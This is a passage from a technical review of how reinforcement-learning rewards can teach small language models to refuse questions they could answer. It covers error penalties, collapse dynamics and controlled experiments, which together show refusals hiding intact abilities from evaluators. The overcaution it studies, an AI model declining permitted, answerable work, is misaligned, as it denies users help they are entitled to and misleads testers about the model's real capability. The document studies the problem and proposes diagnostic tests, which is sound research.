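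Refusals can also make a restored skill look new. Suppose a small model could solve half of a set of problems before RL and now declines 99.9 per cent of the time. There is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 samples will contain no attempt. The skill is then outside the model's accessible support, as judged by its normal responses, so a tester would conclude that a few updates had created the skill when they had only restored it. As with repeated sampling, the tester can avoid this mistake by using a prompt that requires an answer, or a checkpoint from before the model learned to decline.

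Greenblatt and colleagues use a different definition, under which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. This excludes abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. A prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a request to translate French words may tell the model to act as a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, nobody has shown that Sheikh's damaged copy had its old skill, because neither prompting method fully restored it. The definition seems too narrow for diagnosing a low score, since retraining on 160 examples restored nearly all of the skill.

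*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a way to measure whether training elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. The tester adds up the model's prediction loss, in bits, on each training example before the model learns from it. Subtracting the loss that would remain under the final model gives an estimate of how much useful information training added to the parameters. A small estimate relative to the improvement suggests elicitation, and a large one suggests teaching.

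A learned refusal should take little information to undo on this measure. If a model begins a worked solution 2 per cent of the time, a demonstration that begins one carries log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, of surprise at that point. If the model also lacks the method, many later steps will add surprise too, and the total could be much larger. The information gained per example should also fall steadily during elicitation, whereas during teaching it may rise for a time as the model forms the new skill. The paper works these patterns out in toy models, so testers can't yet use it to set a cut-off in bits for a real 7-billion-parameter model.

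For now, a comparison with another model is more practical than a definition. The tester can fix the token limit, the number of updates and the required R_k in advance, then give the same retraining to the suspect model and to one of similar size that fails even when it has to answer. If the suspect model recovers within a few updates and the other barely improves, suppression is by far the better explanation. A slow recovery would be ambiguous, because in the counting experiment by Jain and colleagues, reviving a skill could take 3,000 updates and teaching it took 4,500.

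## Why some rewards teach a model to refuse

Some refusals disappear after brief retraining. Reinforcement learning can explain them only if something in its reward favours declining to answer, but the usual reward for mathematics favours answering.

In the simplest form of RLVR, a right answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering scores q on average. A guess therefore never scores worse than declining, and on average it scores better whenever q is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank, where a student who bluffs outscores an equally able one who admits to being unsure. The paper uses the comparison to explain why models make things up, but the same incentive also discourages refusals.

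Suppose a model gives eight responses to one problem: one right, four wrong and three "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8, so training makes the right answer more likely and the other seven responses, including the refusals, less likely. If none of the eight is right, nothing changes, so a model that already tends to decline can keep declining on problems it never solves. A small model that has had only this kind of RL and still declines half a test probably learned to decline earlier, perhaps from fine-tuning demonstrations.

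### The three-part reward

To discourage wrong answers, designers can give +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong one, where λ is the penalty. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, set out what this reward favours. The expected score of answering is:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Declining always scores 0, so answering is better when (1 + λ)q − λ is above zero, that is, when q is above the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). Statisticians have known this result, called Chow's rule, since 1970.

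| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | Expected score of answering when q = 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.70 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.50 |
| 20 | 95.2% | −2.15 |

With a penalty of 9 or 20, a model that maximises its expected reward will decline a question it would get right 85 per cent of the time. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the model has a 95 per cent chance of getting each of the first 100 right and an 85 per cent chance on each of the other 100. Trained with a penalty of 9, it answers the first 100, gets about 95 right and declines the other 100. Its raw accuracy is about 47.5 per cent, but it would have scored about 90 per cent if it had answered everything.

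The tester can also use the threshold to check whether a model's refusals fit its reward. If they do, q is below the threshold on every question the model declines, so its forced-answer accuracy on those questions should be below the threshold too, apart from random variation. At a penalty of 9, forced-answer accuracies of 20 per cent and 85 per cent both fit the reward, but 97 per cent does not. With an accuracy that high, either the model misjudges its chances of answering correctly, or training has made it decline more than the reward justifies.

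Other designers give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a small reward for declining. The threshold then equals that small reward, so a reward of 0.05 should make a model decline only when its chance of being right is below 5 per cent. Yet Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *To Answer or to Abstain* that a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained from scratch with this reward refused 99.9 per cent of questions. Early in training, before it had learned to search well, the agent may have had less than a 5 per cent chance of answering most questions correctly. Declining would then have scored higher on average, but once the agent declined everything, it had no way to improve.

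### How training can overshoot the threshold

The threshold describes the best policy, which training may not reach. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how training can instead end in near-total refusal, even on questions the model can answer.

They treat the choice between answering and declining as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is the log odds of answering and σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) converts log odds into a probability. A v of 2 means that the model answers 88 per cent of the time, and a v of −5 means that it answers 0.7 per cent of the time. For a single question, training moves v at this rate:

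σ′(v) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

Inside the brackets, (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected score of answering, which pushes v up when positive and down when negative. The term β(v − v₀) comes from the KL penalty, which pulls v back towards v₀, the gate's value before training, with strength β. The factor σ′(v) is the gate's sensitivity, meaning how much the probability of answering changes when v moves slightly. It equals σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)), so it is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never answers.

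The sensitivity multiplies the whole bracket, so the effects of the reward and the KL penalty shrink together. A model that answers once in 1,000 attempts produces very few answers for the reward to act on. The KL penalty also has little effect, because it is averaged over the new model's own responses, and nearly all of those are refusals.

The KL penalty also does little to stop a model from learning to decline every question. If the reference model declines 12 per cent of the time, a model that always declines has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At a β of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points per question. The reverse divergence, KL(reference ‖ new model), would grow without limit as the new model's probability of answering approached zero, but standard RLHF does not use it.

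### The three conditions for collapse

A fading push alone would not cause a collapse. If every question had its own gate, each gate would settle where the bracket equals zero, at v = v₀ + [(1 + λ)q − λ]/β. With a small β, the model would answer nearly all questions above the threshold and decline nearly all those below it. In the cases Che and colleagues analyse, a collapse happens only when three conditions hold together.

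One condition for collapse is that answering every question loses points on average. This happens when q, the chance of a correct answer, averages below the threshold across the training questions. In the simulations, half the questions are easy, with a q of 90 per cent, and half are hard, with a q of 20 per cent, so the average is 55 per cent. When λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4.5, the threshold is 82 per cent. Answering an easy question then earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. When λ is 1, the threshold falls to 50 per cent and the simulated model does not collapse.

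This condition may be common when the training questions are hard. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that scores answers +1, 0 or −1. When it launched, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. If those models decline whenever their confidence falls below a sharp cut-off, a negative score implies that training with the same reward would at first push them towards refusing. The assumption of a sharp cut-off is plausible but untested. Mixing in easier questions could avoid the problem.

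The questions must also share a bounded readout, which in the simulated model is v = b + kφ. Here b is the same for every question, and φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that helps distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Hard questions lower b much more than easy ones raise it, so the probability of answering falls for both. A larger k would separate the two groups, but because φ is bounded, the gap in v between them can't exceed the size of k, which grows only with the logarithm of training time. When Che and colleagues removed the bound on the signal, the simulated model recovered.

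Finally, the model must have the option to decline during training. If it had to answer every question, its refusal rate could not rise.

The collapse is hard to notice because the average reward per question rises throughout. This average equals coverage times the average score of an attempted answer. In this example, an attempted answer scores about −1.475 as long as the model attempts easy and hard questions equally often.

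| Coverage | Gate sensitivity σ′(v) | Average reward per question |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.106 | −1.30 |
| 50% | 0.250 | −0.74 |
| 10% | 0.090 | −0.15 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.0015 |

A developer who watched only the reward would see it climb from −1.30 to almost 0 and conclude that training was working, even though a model that answered only the easy half would earn +0.225 per question. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, so doubling t roughly halves the loss. Recording coverage alongside reward would reveal the problem early.

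The model can recover from the collapse as k grows and it slowly starts to favour easy questions again, but this can take far longer than any realistic training run. With λ at 4.5, one simulated model began answering again after about 33,000 units of training time, and two others had not recovered after 10 million.

A collapse of this kind should hide an ability but leave it mostly intact, because a model that almost never answers gets almost no training signal about *how* to answer. In a simulation where the model's accuracy could also change, its average q moved by only about 0.0001 during the collapse. However, that simulation used separate parameters for answers and refusals, while a real language model uses the same parameters for both.

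### How normalising rewards changes the penalty

Training may also apply a different penalty from the one designers chose. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem, usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

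Suppose a model declines seven times out of eight, and its one answer is wrong. With λ at 9, the rewards are −9 and seven zeros. Their average is −1.125 and their standard deviation is 2.98, so the wrong answer gets a normalised score of −2.65. With λ at 1, the average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the wrong answer still gets −2.65. If the one answer were right, it would get +2.65 with either value of λ.

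The average push towards answering is therefore 2.65 × (2q − 1), which is positive when q is above one half. Che and colleagues show that once a question gets fewer than about one answer per group on average, training behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever penalty the designers chose.

For a question with a q of 70 per cent and a λ of 4.5, the intended penalty makes answers rarer while they are common, because 70 per cent is below the threshold of 82 per cent. Once answers are rare, the effective penalty of 1 makes them more common again. If the question has its own gate, the model settles at roughly one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it declines. If q is below one half, answers don't become more common again.

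The size of the penalty can have no effect on training even when the model often answers. He et al. show that this happens in any group with only two different rewards, such as four right answers, four wrong answers and no refusals. In their training runs, most groups had only one or two different rewards. They therefore subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way declined to answer more often when the prompt demanded higher accuracy.

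Without the division, very large penalties can make training unstable. He and colleagues reduce the penalties by multiplying all three rewards by the same number, which does not change the threshold. For example, rewards of +1, 0 and −9 can become +0.1, 0 and −0.9.

Dropping the division restores the intended penalty but does not prevent a collapse, because the mechanism that Che and colleagues describe also works when rewards are only centred on their average. Another common fix is to discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new ones. At an answer rate of 1 in 1,000, about 99 per cent of groups of eight contain only refusals, so discarding them avoids updates that would do nothing. But the reward's expected push towards refusal per response sampled stays the same.

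### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty

A fixed reward for declining treats an easy question and an impossible one alike. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust it using the group of responses that GRPO already samples. They estimate difficulty as p̂, the share of attempted answers that are right. With rewards of +1 and −1, declining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂, so they set its value at:

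(1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂

Declining is then worth +1 if every attempt was wrong, 0 if half were right and −1 if all were right.

Including 1 − 2p̂ directly in the reward for refusals would raise the group's average reward on hard questions, which would weaken the signal for the rare right answers. Pan and colleagues instead normalise the ordinary +1, 0 and −1 rewards first, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the normalised score of each refusal.

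Used as a reward rule, this adjustment does not move the threshold. The average reward is 2p̂ − 1 for answering and 1 − 2p̂ for declining, so answering is better only when p̂ is above one half, as before. The adjustment doubles the difference between the two rewards, so it should teach the model more strongly when to answer and when to decline.

The adjustment works only if the model still attempts some answers. If all eight responses are refusals, p̂ can't be calculated and there is no adjustment, so the method can't get the model to resume answering a question it has stopped attempting. With only one attempt, p̂ is either 0 or 1. A model with an 85 per cent chance of answering a question correctly would get its single attempt wrong 15 per cent of the time, and in those cases the adjustment would reward declining as strongly as if the question were impossible.

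### Training confidence instead of refusals

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to decline from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It then receives:

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much correctness counts. The rest is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 on this part if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong.

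The expected score changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c). It rises while c is below q and falls once c is above it, so the best confidence to report is q, the model's true chance of being right. No gate multiplies this rate, so the signal doesn't disappear when confidence is low. The model declines only after training, when a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold.

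The correctness term is necessary because the Brier part alone can reward a model for getting worse. An honest model with a q of 0.3 gets 0.79 from it on average, but one with a q of 0.1 gets 0.91, because it can be more certain that it is wrong. With α at 2, the totals become 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model scores higher. Che and colleagues show that α must be above 1 for the reward to rise with accuracy at every level.

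In the simulation with the clearest signal, the best possible policy answers 46.9 per cent of questions. The confidence method answered 44.2 per cent, and the model trained to decline answered none. The confidence method also makes a low score much easier to diagnose, because the model produces an answer to every question and a tester can set the threshold to zero and grade them all.

The advantage depends on keeping the training signal continuous. When Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the model again had a region where it learned nothing, and its results got worse. They haven't tested confidence that a model states in words; in their language-model experiments, a small added component read confidence from the model's internal state.

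Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, recommend a similar separation, in which developers train only for accuracy and a separate estimator decides which answers to withhold. When they retrained models with TruthRL, an RL method that uses the three-part reward, varying the reward for declining barely changed coverage. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Both results are consistent with the theory, which predicts a collapse only when its conditions hold.

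### Safety refusals learned from preferences

The people whose choices train an RLHF reward model usually prefer a refusal when a request is dangerous. If the reward model associates refusals with the wording of those requests as well as with the danger, the model trained with it can learn to refuse harmless requests that are worded similarly.

Suppose the training data contains 100 comparisons whose prompts mention acid. In 90 of them the request is dangerous and people prefer the refusal, and in the other 10 they prefer the helpful answer. A reward model usually calculates the probability that people prefer one response to another as σ(the difference between their scores), where σ is the logistic function. If it relied only on the word "acid", it would learn to score refusals ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than helpful answers. It would then favour refusing the dilution problem by the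 same margin, although nobody had preferred a refusal there.

In the ideal RL solution, those 2.2 extra points would reduce a 30 to 1 preference for solving the dilution problem to about 3 to 1 when β is 1. When β is 0.5, refusing becomes more likely than solving, by about 2.7 to 1. A real reward model's score depends on much more than one word, so the effect should usually be smaller. Comparisons in which people favor helpful answers to harmless questions about acid would reduce it further.

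Refusals could also spread even when the reward model makes no mistakes. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to refuse dangerous prompts can also make it more likely to refuse harmless ones. RLHF can correct this if its training prompts include harmless questions about topics like acid, because the model will sometimes refuse them and receive a low score. Direct preference optimization usually learns from a fixed set of responses, so it has less opportunity to correct refusals that aren't in the set. Only measurements before and after safety training can show how often refusals spread this way.

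An error penalty teaches a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, so replacing acid with orange squash in a problem should make little difference if the numbers stay the same. A safety refusal, however, should disappear when the word "acid" is removed, even if the arithmetic becomes harder. If a model declines easy chemistry problems but attempts difficult ones about squash, the error penalty is unlikely to be causing the refusals.

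### What the theory leaves open

In Che and colleagues' analysis, the gate is a single choice made before the answer begins. Real refusals can take many forms and start anywhere in a response, and the researchers have not tested refusals without a fixed decision point. They extend their proof to whole responses only when answers and refusals use separate parameters, whereas in an ordinary language model they share them. The proof also leaves out several features of practical RL, such as limits on the size of each update.

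Under the theory, some error penalties need not cause a collapse. TruthRL and TIAR reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal, and Che and colleagues note that both used a λ of 1. At that setting the threshold is only 50 per cent, so answering everything is less likely to lower the score, and an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing.

The theory is harder to apply to long reasoning because q changes as the model works. A model might have a 50 per cent chance of solving the acid problem when it starts and a 90 per cent chance once it has found the 3 litres of acid. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule that stops the model at any token where the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for declining. They prove that, if the expected reward is known exactly, this rule does at least as well as deciding before the first token.

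Davidov and colleagues apply their rule from outside the model, using a small network that estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state. They don't train the model to decline, so their results can't show whether RL would cause a collapse when a model can give up at any point. A small tendency to stop at each step could add up over a long solution, as a small error rate does in the Tower of Hanoi.

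## Small models trained to refuse in controlled experiments

Several research teams have trained small models with rewards that could teach them to decline questions they can answer. Their experiments are the best evidence that this happens in practice. A released model's refusals could have come from any of its many training stages, but an experimenter can start several runs from the same model and change only the reward. If the runs then differ consistently in how often they decline, the reward is the cause. The experimenter can also make the trained model answer, which measures its ability separately from how often it declines.

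### Factual questions that a model stopped answering

Che and colleagues tested their theory of collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave it short factual questions and scored it +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −4.5 for a wrong answer, so answering beat declining only when the model had more than an 82 per cent chance of being right. Four fifths of the training questions were hard, and the model got them right 15 to 35 per cent of the time. The rest were easy, and it got them right at least 90 per cent of the time. On this mix, a model that answered everything would lose points on average.

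The first token of each response had to be either an answer symbol or a decline symbol, and the decline symbol ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model. They tracked this probability on easy questions outside the training data, using 500 questions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows the median across questions.

| Model and reward | Start | Update 10 | End of training |
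|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full reward (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004–0.008 | below 0.00002 |
| 1.5B, no reward from hard questions (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, full reward (one run) | 0.555 | near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, no reward from hard questions (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

Within ten updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering nearly all of the easy questions to declining nearly all of them. A tester who graded its normal responses would have scored it close to zero.

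Che and colleagues tested whether the model could still answer by fixing the first token to the answering symbol and sampling 256 answers to each question at several points in training. On average, 94 to 97 per cent were right. Because the model could have forgotten some questions even with a high average, they also tested each question separately. A question passed only if its 256 answers gave 95 per cent confidence that the model's chance of being right was above the 82 per cent threshold, which takes about 220 right answers. At update 10, between 486 and 498 of the 500 questions passed, depending on the run. Between 432 and 461 passed at every main checkpoint, including the last, after 8,000 updates.

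The model declined the certified questions even though it still had the ability to answer them and the reward favoured answering. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the high forced-answer accuracy, because the researchers checked 3,600 grades by hand and found that the grading program had often rejected right answers but had hardly ever accepted wrong ones.

The second row of the table shows what caused the refusals. Each run had a paired control that used the same random choices and still applied the KL penalty to the hard questions, but left out their rewards. The control never stopped answering the easy questions, so the penalties for wrong answers to hard questions taught the model to decline easy ones. By the end of training, the reward had no measurable effect on the collapsed model, and the KL penalty had almost none, as the theory predicts.

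Training on the same questions could also improve the model. When Che and colleagues removed the option to decline and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its confidence, its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The share of questions it answered, with a confidence threshold applied after training, rose from 47 to about 80 per cent.

The 7-billion-parameter model differed in two ways. Before this training began, the option to decline had already reduced the share of answerable questions it answered from 91 to 51 per cent. The error penalty then made it almost completely stop answering for roughly 6,000 updates, but it started again between updates 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median probability of answering was 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so it still declined many questions. This was a single run, so it doesn't show whether larger models generally recover.

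These experiments show that RL can hide an ability in a small model almost completely. They don't show that it can hide reasoning ability, because the questions had short factual answers and the models' decision to answer or refuse came before any other text. The researchers also chose training questions that met the conditions for collapse, and both models came from the same family.

### Logic puzzles with different error penalties

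After their prompts failed to make most frontier models decline, Mohamadi and colleagues used RL to train small models to decline reasoning problems. In their main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B solved Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Anna would be one too, but then her statement would be false. Ben must therefore be a knave and Anna a knight. The experiment's puzzles had five to seven people and therefore 32 to 128 possible answers, so guessing would rarely work.

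The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each error penalty λ from 0 to 20, on the same 80,000 puzzles and with almost the same settings. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy, and one third had more complicated statements.

With the penalty λ at 0, the model almost never declined, and it solved about 84 per cent of the test puzzles. With λ at 1, 2 and 5, it declined 5 to 10 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones. With λ at 1, it got 77.5 per cent of all the puzzles right, declined 19.5 per cent and got 3 per cent wrong.

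With λ at 10, the model declined 97 per cent of the easy puzzles around update 80, but only about 10 per cent by update 300. It kept declining more than 95 per cent of the hard ones. With λ at 20, the model ended up declining everything according to the main text, but still answered some puzzles according to a caption in the appendix, so its exact refusal rate is uncertain.

The length limit probably contributed to these refusals. A response that ran past 4,096 tokens lost 1.5 times as many points as a wrong answer, and the prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model couldn't finish in about that length. At the start of training, 90 per cent of responses to hard puzzles and 25 per cent of responses to easy ones reached the limit. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59 per cent included reasons such as "this is taking too long". Some of the models might therefore have solved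 more puzzles with a higher limit.

### Whether the puzzle models kept their ability

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the penalties taught the models when to answer and did not reduce their ability to reason. They consider the recovery of the λ = 10 model the most compelling evidence. The recovery shows that near-total refusal can be temporary, but between updates 80 and 300 the model trained on more than 56,000 further puzzles, with eight responses sampled for each, which is enough practice to relearn a skill or learn it for the first time. Forcing a copy saved at update 80 to answer would show how much the model could already do.

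The pattern of refusals is limited evidence that a model could solve the puzzles it declines. A model that declines hard puzzles more often than easy ones must have some information about difficulty, but it could be declining the hard ones because it can't solve them. Accuracy on attempted puzzles rose above 99 per cent with λ at 10, but that figure excludes the declined puzzles.

The λ = 0 model, trained without a penalty, solved 84 per cent of the puzzles overall, so it must have solved about half of the hard ones even if it solved every easy one. The λ = 10 model declined nearly all of the hard puzzles, including many that the otherwise similar λ = 0 model could solve. It may never have learned to solve them, however, because it rarely attempted them during training.

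Repeated responses from the λ = 10 model are better evidence. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles that the λ = 0 model usually solved and the λ = 10 model usually declined. On three of them, the λ = 10 model gave the right answer in 22 to 31 per cent of its responses and declined in all the others, so it could solve these three. It declined the other two every time, which leaves its ability on them unknown. The researchers chose all five as striking examples, so they don't show how common such cases are.

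The researchers got the clearest result by repeating the same prompt whenever the λ = 1 model declined, until it answered or ran out of tries. With up to 64 tries, the share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, and the share it declined fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent. About 79 per cent of the answers that replaced refusals were right (15 of 19 percentage points).

Repeated guessing can't explain this gain, as it could a gain in pass@k, because the procedure stopped at the first answer, right or wrong. The λ = 1 model's final score was also higher than that of the λ = 0 model, which reached only 88 per cent even when the researchers took the most common of many responses. The λ = 1 model could therefore solve most of the puzzles it had declined.

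The model's accuracy would probably have been below 79 per cent if the researchers had forced an answer at the end of every unsuccessful try. The model still chose when to answer, and it may have done so mainly on tries where its reasoning went well.

### What a forced-answer test would add

Asking the λ = 20 model again doesn't help if it declines every time. Mohamadi and colleagues report no forced-answer test, so their results don't show what this model could do.

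Training pushed the λ = 20 model further towards refusal than the reward justified. With a penalty of 20, a model that always declines scores 0, while the λ = 10 model would average +0.559 points per puzzle. The λ = 20 model could have scored higher by answering only the puzzles it was almost sure of, if it had learned to solve them.

To force an answer while still letting the model reason, the tester could remove the instruction about declining and replace any "I don't know" with a request for its best solution. If the model tends to give up early, the tester could also add "Wait" and let it continue, as Sheikh did. Random guessing would solve only five or six of 300 puzzles.

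The λ = 20 model's score should be compared with the scores of the model from before RL and the λ = 0 model on the same test. If the λ = 20 model scored about as well as the λ = 0 model, it had learned to solve the puzzles and the refusals were hiding that ability. If it scored about as well as the starting model, RL had taught it to decline before it learned to do better. It would then be no less able than before RL, but it would be less able than the λ = 0 model. A score below the starting model's would suggest that the training had damaged its reasoning.

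The second result is quite possible, because much of the early benefit of RL can come from learning to finish answers within the length limit. In a related experiment with medical questions, 30 updates of ordinary RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 32.9 to 48.0 per cent, almost entirely because the model stopped reaching that limit before it had finished. A model that starts refusing every question early in training would get little practice at this.

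### Competition mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They tested each model on 2,538 problems, with 16 responses to each. They then checked how the λ = 0 model had done on the problems that each model declined at least half the time.

| Penalty λ | Right | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted problems | λ = 0 model's accuracy on the declined problems |
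|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

The last column substitutes for a forced-answer test, with the λ = 0 model answering the problems that the other models declined. Its accuracy is below the answer threshold in every row, so on average the refusals fit the reward. The λ = 0 model got most of the problems declined at λ = 1 wrong, but it solved three quarters of those declined at λ = 10. The size of the penalty can therefore determine whether the refusals produced by this kind of training mostly reflect missing ability.

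The λ = 10 model was highly accurate on the problems it attempted mostly because it attempted easier ones. On the problems it did not usually decline, it was right 95.8 per cent of the time and the λ = 0 model was right about 95.5 per cent of the time, so the penalty had not noticeably changed how well the model solved the problems it attempted.

Asking again helped less than it had with the puzzles. With up to 16 tries, the λ = 1 model's score rose from 87.6 to 90.3 per cent, so fewer than half of its refusals turned into right answers. That share is consistent with the 33.6 per cent in the table.

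The prompts in this experiment stated the penalty, so the models differed in their instructions as well as their rewards, but the instructions seem to have had little effect. When the researchers trained one model with a different penalty stated each time, its refusal rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. In the medical experiment, changing the stated penalty from 1 to 5 before any penalty training barely changed how often the model declined.

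### Rewards that cost fewer right answers

The two studies below report that small models can learn to abstain without losing many right answers. Their results depend heavily on the reward and on what the model learned before RL.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions. They gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for declining from −0.5 to 0.3. If q is the chance of being right, answering earns 2q − 1 on average, so declining earns more when q is below (1 + reward for declining)/2.

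| Reward for declining | Answer threshold | Granite: right / declined | Qwen: right / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 44.8% / 6.6% | 65.4% / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 0% | 60.6% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 41.0% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for declining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. For Granite, this is true only where training barely changed how often it declined. At a reward of −0.25, it kept its accuracy but declined about as often as before, and at 0 it lost two thirds of its right answers. Qwen did better, though at a reward of 0.3 its right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 points. The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

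The results closely match the first condition for collapse. When Granite had no option to decline, it got 46.8 per cent right. Its refusals jumped when the threshold rose from 37.5 to 50 per cent, the step at which answering everything became worse than declining everything. Qwen got 67.5 per cent right, slightly above the highest threshold in the experiment, and it never declined every question.

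On open-ended problems from MATH, the same kind of RL taught Granite no abstention at all. The model had written "I don't know" in only 0.03 per cent of its responses beforehand, so training had almost no refusals to reward. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite before RL on examples that gave "I don't know" as the answer to every question it had previously got wrong. With the reward for declining at −0.25 in both cases, the results were very different:

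| Training before RL | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" answers | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |

The reward was the same, so the demonstrations made the difference. The reward still affected how often the fine-tuned model refused: it declined 5.4 per cent of the problems at a reward of −0.95 and 96.1 per cent at a reward of 0. Neither fine-tuning nor RL alone explains the refusals in this experiment. Jha and colleagues did not force the model to answer, so we can't tell from the 8.6 per cent whether it could still solve most of the problems that the other version got right.

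Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used a reward that directly discourages unnecessary refusals. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-3B, learned to decline questions that lack information, such as a request for x² + y when y is not defined. They trained it first on about 4,600 demonstrations, then with RL on a mix of roughly 70 per cent answerable and 30 per cent unanswerable questions.

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
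|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3, or 1 if it also identifies what is missing |

Every response in the correct format earned one extra point. Excluding that point, a model that declined everything would average between −0.61 and −0.40, while a model that answered everything would score at least 0. Drifting towards total refusal would therefore lower the reward, whereas in the factual experiment it raised the reward.

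Liang and colleagues report that the model improved on unanswerable questions and still performed strongly on answerable ones. They also measured how often it said "I don't know" to answerable questions, a rate testers need to detect when learned refusals are hiding ability. However, the model learned to detect missing information rather than to judge whether it could solve a complete problem, so the result doesn't show that a reward for admitting uncertainty would be equally safe.

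### When refusal took over

Except for Granite after fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, the runs that ended in near-total refusal had a threshold well above the accuracy the model could reach by answering every question. In the factual experiment, the threshold was 82 per cent and the model's average accuracy on the training mix was about 46 per cent. For Granite with a reward of 0.3, the figures were 65 and 47 per cent. In the medical experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a penalty of 10 set the threshold at 91 per cent. The model could get about half the questions right, but it declined more than 99 per cent of them.

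The fine-tuned Granite fits this pattern less clearly. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it declined 96.1 per cent of the MATH problems, although Granite had got about half of them right before any of this training. The fine-tuning had already taught it to decline and may also have made it less accurate, because it got only 25.2 per cent right at a reward of −0.95, when it answered nearly everything.

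A threshold above average accuracy did not always have this effect. With λ at 10, the threshold for the MATH problems was 91 per cent, above the λ = 0 model's accuracy of 88.5 per cent, but the λ = 10 model still answered about two thirds of the time. The same penalty caused a temporary collapse on the easy puzzles. These results are compatible with the theory, in which a threshold above average accuracy is necessary for the effect but not sufficient. The experiments also differed in their models, training algorithms and use of the KL penalty, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

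### Recognising the pattern in a released model

In the clearest cases, a model declined questions under its normal prompt but got most of them right when it had to answer or had another chance. A tester can check any released model for this pattern without knowing what reward it was trained on.

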